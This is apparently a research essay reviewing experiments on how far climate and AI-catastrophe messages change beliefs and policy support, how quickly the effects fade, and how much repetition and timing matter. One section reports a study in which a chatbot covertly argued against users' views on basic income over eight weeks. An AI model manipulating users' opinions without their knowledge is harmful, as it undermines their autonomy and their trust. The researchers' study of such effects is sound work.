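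There is little evidence for a backfire effect. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in 2011 that dire climate messages that offered no solution increased scepticism among people who strongly believe that the world is just, while dire messages with a solution reduced it. People with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, note that psychologists disagree about whether the effect of a dire message depends on offering a solution.

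The 60-country results loosely fit the idea. The "doom and gloom" text lowered policy support among conservatives, while a text about past successes of collective action, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, raised belief and policy support among both liberals and conservatives. But the two texts differed in many ways besides whether they offered hope.

If the idea is right, it should worry AI campaigners in particular. The Next Web reports that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively, so many readers may doubt that the proposed remedy would work. An early date also leaves less time for any remedy to work. A campaigner who wants to say "within three years" could test the message with and without a paragraph on what a government could do in that time, to see whether readers are more inclined to dismiss the date when the paragraph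 is missing.

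## Why are the effects of a single message small, and how long do they last?

Rode and colleagues found that reading a climate message made people more convinced or concerned by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, which is two points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who has just read a message will be more convinced or concerned than a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message had no effect. Messages vary, but the pooled results suggest that the true effect of a new one would probably fall between −0.04 and 0.19 standard deviations, and even an effect of 0.19 would raise the figure to only 55 times in 100.

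A single message has little effect mainly because most readers already have a view, and because support for a policy depends on much more than how worried people are. The effect often fades within weeks, though there is less evidence about this. Longer and more direct arguments seem to work better, at least while people are paying attention.

### Most readers have heard it before

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, found that justifying emissions cuts by their benefits to the economy, communities or health did not reliably raise policy support, intentions to act or willingness to get involved as a citizen. Some campaigners had hoped these benefits would win more support because they were closer to people's own lives. In two experiments with 1,675 Americans, randomly chosen groups read either one of these justifications or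 the usual one, that cutting emissions limits the risks of climate change. Sceptics did not respond to the alternative justifications either.

Bernauer and McGrath argue that people come to such an experiment "pre-treated". They have already heard years of competing claims about climate change, many from sources they chose because they agreed with them, so one more paragraph adds little to what they know.

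If that is right, a small effect in an experiment doesn't show that communication as a whole achieves little, because the control group has already heard most of the same messages. Suppose the first message someone reads raises their concern by 10 points, and each later one adds half as much as the last. Ten messages raise concern by almost 20 points. An experimenter who then shows an eleventh message to half of a sample of people who have read those ten will find a rise of about 0.01 points, and may conclude that messages don't work.

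*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that messages about scientists' agreement had larger effects on people who were less familiar with them. Warnings about AI catastrophe could therefore have larger effects than climate messages for now, since fewer people have spent decades hearing them. That advantage should shrink as AI gets more news coverage.

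### From a fact to a policy

A message can easily change what people believe about the fact it states while hardly changing anything else. In the 27-country test of 10,527 people, some participants read that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. This reduced misperceptions of the scientific consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. Beliefs about climate change itself strengthened by only 0.06 to 0.10, and worry rose by 0.05, which could be chance. Support for public action did not rise directly.

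News articles had a similar effect on sceptics. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* analysed the answers of 935 climate sceptics who had read one of 60 articles on climate change or an article on something else. Those who read about climate change thought it more urgent, by 0.23 standard deviations, but scored only 0.07 higher on an index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, actions and a donation. If the index is a simple average, the average effect on the three outcomes other than beliefs was just 0.02.

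Policy support is harder to change because people also consider what a policy would cost them, whether it would work and whether they trust whoever would run it. Suppose a reader thinks that AI has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a proposed law has a 10% chance of preventing it. She therefore expects the law to lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points. If a message that presents the catastrophe as near raises her estimate of the risk to 5%, she expects the law to lower it by 0.5 points. If someone instead convinces her that the law has a 50% chance of working, she expects it to lower the risk by 2 points, although she is no more worried than before.

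The burden of a policy matters most when people would feel it every day. In *The role and limits of strategic framing for promoting sustainable consumption*, Fesenfeld, Sun and colleagues (2021) gave 9,750 people in China, Germany and the United States common arguments for eating less meat and fish or for driving less. In all three countries, the arguments were unlikely to change concern, willingness to pay or support for policies to reduce either by much. Most people would notice limits on AI development less in their daily lives than a tax on meat, so they may be more open to argument about them.

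### How much can better wording help?

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to mention the other side's arguments. It drew on 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The better option was typically about 0.2 standard deviations more persuasive than the worse one.

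The table shows six of the choices, with results converted to *d*. The last column gives the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall.

| Choice | Average advantage (*d*) | Probable range in a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Describing gains instead of losses | 0.03 | −0.30 to 0.37 |
| Describing an identifiable victim | 0.10 | −0.35 to 0.57 |
| Presenting the threat as more severe | 0.23 | −0.21 to 0.69 |
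| Presenting people as more vulnerable to it | 0.32 | −0.51 to 1.20 |
| Presenting the recommended response as more effective | 0.40 | −0.30 to 1.16 |
| Giving more evidence | 0.46 | 0.08 to 0.86 |

The fourth row is the closest to a proximizing message, because "you and your family" tells readers they are vulnerable. Its average effect is respectable, but a writer can't count on it, because in some studies a message that plays down people's vulnerability will do better. The same is true of 28 of the 30 choices, and giving more evidence is one of the two exceptions. Specifying the audience or type of message more narrowly hardly made the results more predictable.

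The choice between two messages makes a difference of 0.2, while reading a climate message at all makes a difference of only 0.08. The subject matter probably explains part of this gap. Many of the studies behind the 0.2 figure were about things like buying a product or giving to charity, on which people hold weaker views than they do on climate change. Those studies were also small, with a median of 161 participants, and O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that the averages may be too high if studies with weak results were less likely to be included.

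A more recent experiment also suggests that refining an already reasonable message adds little to its effect. Argyle et al. (2025) used AI to argue against people's political views. The arguments changed attitudes, but tailoring them to each person's traits or letting people debate with the AI was only slightly more effective than a single generic message.

### How quickly do the effects fade?

Most experiments on near messages measured attitudes within minutes. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022) followed people for longer, surveying the same Americans in four waves and randomly varying the articles they read about climate change. By the fourth wave, 2,898 people remained.

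Immediately after reading science coverage, people held more accurate beliefs and were more supportive of government action, even if they were Republicans or rejected human-caused climate change. Both effects faded over time. Opinion articles that cast doubt on climate science also weakened them, but news stories about the parties' disagreements did not. In GW Today's *Study: Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, Porter called the gains "fleeting" and said the sceptical articles left the benefits of science coverage "all but eliminated".

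*The gateway (mis)belief model* also tested the effect of opposing claims. In its first experiment, everyone read that climate scientists agree, and some people then read misinformation. Those people estimated the level of agreement at 83% on average, compared with 90% among the others. They were also slightly less sure that climate change is happening, but not reliably less worried.

Claims that contradict warnings of AI catastrophe are easy to find, and many come from prominent researchers. Someone who reads a warning may well read a few days later that the whole idea is science fiction. An experiment that measures concern five minutes after the warning misses any effect of that later claim.

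Few researchers report how fast an effect fades. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, do so for a side experiment in which people discussed social media with either a chatbot that presented it favourably or a balanced one. The favourable chatbot improved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and three weeks later the difference was 0.101. If the effect kept fading at that rate, it would halve about every four weeks and fall to 0.02 after twelve. However, the margins of error are wide, and some of the measured decline may be due to chance.

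This roughly fits the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, who found that politicians' statements about AI and jobs no longer affected policy preferences after about two months.

One study reports much more durable effects. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* followed up climate advertising campaigns at four points, the last 229 days after launch. In one campaign, people in the targeted group were 2.25 times as likely to hold an accurate belief about the speed of climate change across all four points. In another, they were 3.5 times as likely to support investment in green energy. A third campaign had no clear effect, perhaps because the question was badly worded.

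These were quasi-experiments, which lack full random assignment. A difference that lasts seven months may be a lasting effect of the adverts, but we would also see it if the two groups had differed from the start. The differences are also far larger than the effects in most randomized climate experiments, so imitating these campaigns is risky until a randomized experiment repeats the result.

### What does an hour add to a paragraph?

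Longer instruction can give people lasting knowledge. Ranney and Clark found that almost no Americans knew the basic mechanism of global warming, and that between 2 and 45 minutes of instruction durably improved their understanding. But understanding how carbon dioxide traps heat is different from worrying about it, and a fact should be easier to retain than a new level of concern if nobody disputes it in the following weeks.

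The closest thing to a test of longer messages about AI catastrophe is a survey at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and helping him explain his case, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

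*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. People were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

The 20-point jump in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the study recorded each answer as the middle of its band, so a fairly small number of people moving up a band was enough to produce the jump. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

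How much people changed depended on how much they had already heard:

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if the others were "pre-treated" in Bernauer and McGrath's sense. But there were only 15 newcomers, and the fall among experts comes from two people.

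These people were also far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and their median estimate was already 50% before it began. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about companies, gave a median of 5%. Those who attended may be unusually open to the argument, and people who think the idea is absurd probably stayed at home.

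The study also had no control group, so not all of the change can be attributed to the arguments. After listening to a speaker for an hour, people may feel some pressure to give the answer he would like, even in an anonymous survey. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 could not be matched to a second one. If some of those 40 left because they were unconvinced, the results from the remaining 89 overstate the effect.

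The second survey also came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the newcomers' extra 12 points lasted until the end of the month. A better study would randomly invite people to either this event or one on another subject, and survey both groups again a month later. Even that study would measure the effect of the whole hour of argument, not of the danger's nearness alone.

### Does repetition help?

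There are good reasons to expect repetition to increase or prolong a message's effect. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that repeating a claim once makes it seem truer, even to people whose views contradict it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports that reminders can prolong the protection people get from a warning about misinformation, apparently by helping them remember it. In one experiment, the reminder repeated the original text about ten days later.

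Campaigners who repeat a warning about AI would probably benefit from both effects. So would people who repeat that the warning is nonsense.

Outside a survey, it is harder to get people to encounter the message at all. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used for everyday tasks. After a month, they instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

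| | Eight weeks of occasional arguments | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical vote | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

Most people got very little repetition over the eight weeks. On average, the chatbot raised basic income two or three times per person. Four in ten never had a conversation in which it mentioned the topic, although the researchers had picked basic income because it comes up easily and had added features to steer people towards economics.

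More exposure didn't seem to help. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third. This is good evidence that a few passing mentions do little, though it is weak evidence about what twenty serious arguments would do.

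The single conversation had a large effect, though the researchers measured it immediately afterwards. Arguments about basic income itself changed people's minds about it, whereas Menon and Zhang's warnings about job losses did not. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but a campaigner who wants support for a particular AI law should probably say more about the law than about the date of the catastrophe.

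### When is a small effect enough?

O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that a small effect can decide a close election, and Velez and colleagues say the same of their effect of 0.034. A hypothetical referendum shows what has to be true for that to happen. Ten million people are about to vote on an AI safety law that would get 49.5% of the vote without a campaign. Three weeks before the vote, 30% of them read a campaign's message, and its effect fades as it did in the experiment on social media.

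The first column uses an effect of 0.08, or about four percentage points. The second column uses 0.01, the average effect of climate messages on policy support.

| | Effect of 0.08 on support | Effect of 0.01 on support |
|---|---|---|
| Gain among readers at once | 4 points | 0.5 points |
| Gain among readers on voting day | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Gain among all voters | 0.72 points | 0.09 points |
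| Extra votes | 72,000 | 9,000 |
| Result | passes with 50.2% | fails with 49.6% |

The argument depends heavily on whether the message changes support for the law or only concern about the danger. It also depends on how many people read it. The 30% here is generous, because most people scroll past most campaign messages, whereas participants in survey experiments are usually paid to read them. If opponents reach as many voters with an equally effective message, the gain disappears.

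The timing of a message could matter as much as its wording. In the chatbot experiment, the effect was 0.099 among people who had given the chatbot an opening to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so within a week. Velez and colleagues caution against treating these figures as causal, because people's own behaviour determined which group they were in. But the figures are consistent with the other evidence that effects fade, so it may be better to save a message for the days before a decision.

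Most AI laws never go to a referendum, so it is less clear when public opinion would affect the outcome. A senator is unlikely to change her vote because national support for a bill has risen from 70% to 71%. She might if 500 more of her constituents write to her in the week of the vote, but a message would then have to change what people do, which is even harder than changing which policies they support.

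O'Keefe and Hoeken advise people choosing between two versions of a message they will send anyway to pick the one that does better on average. That makes sense when the choice has no downside, as when a writer mentions the power grid in the reader's town instead of power grids in general. But giving an early date carries a risk. If ten million people read that a catastrophe will probably come within three years and it doesn't, all of them have a reason to doubt the next warning.
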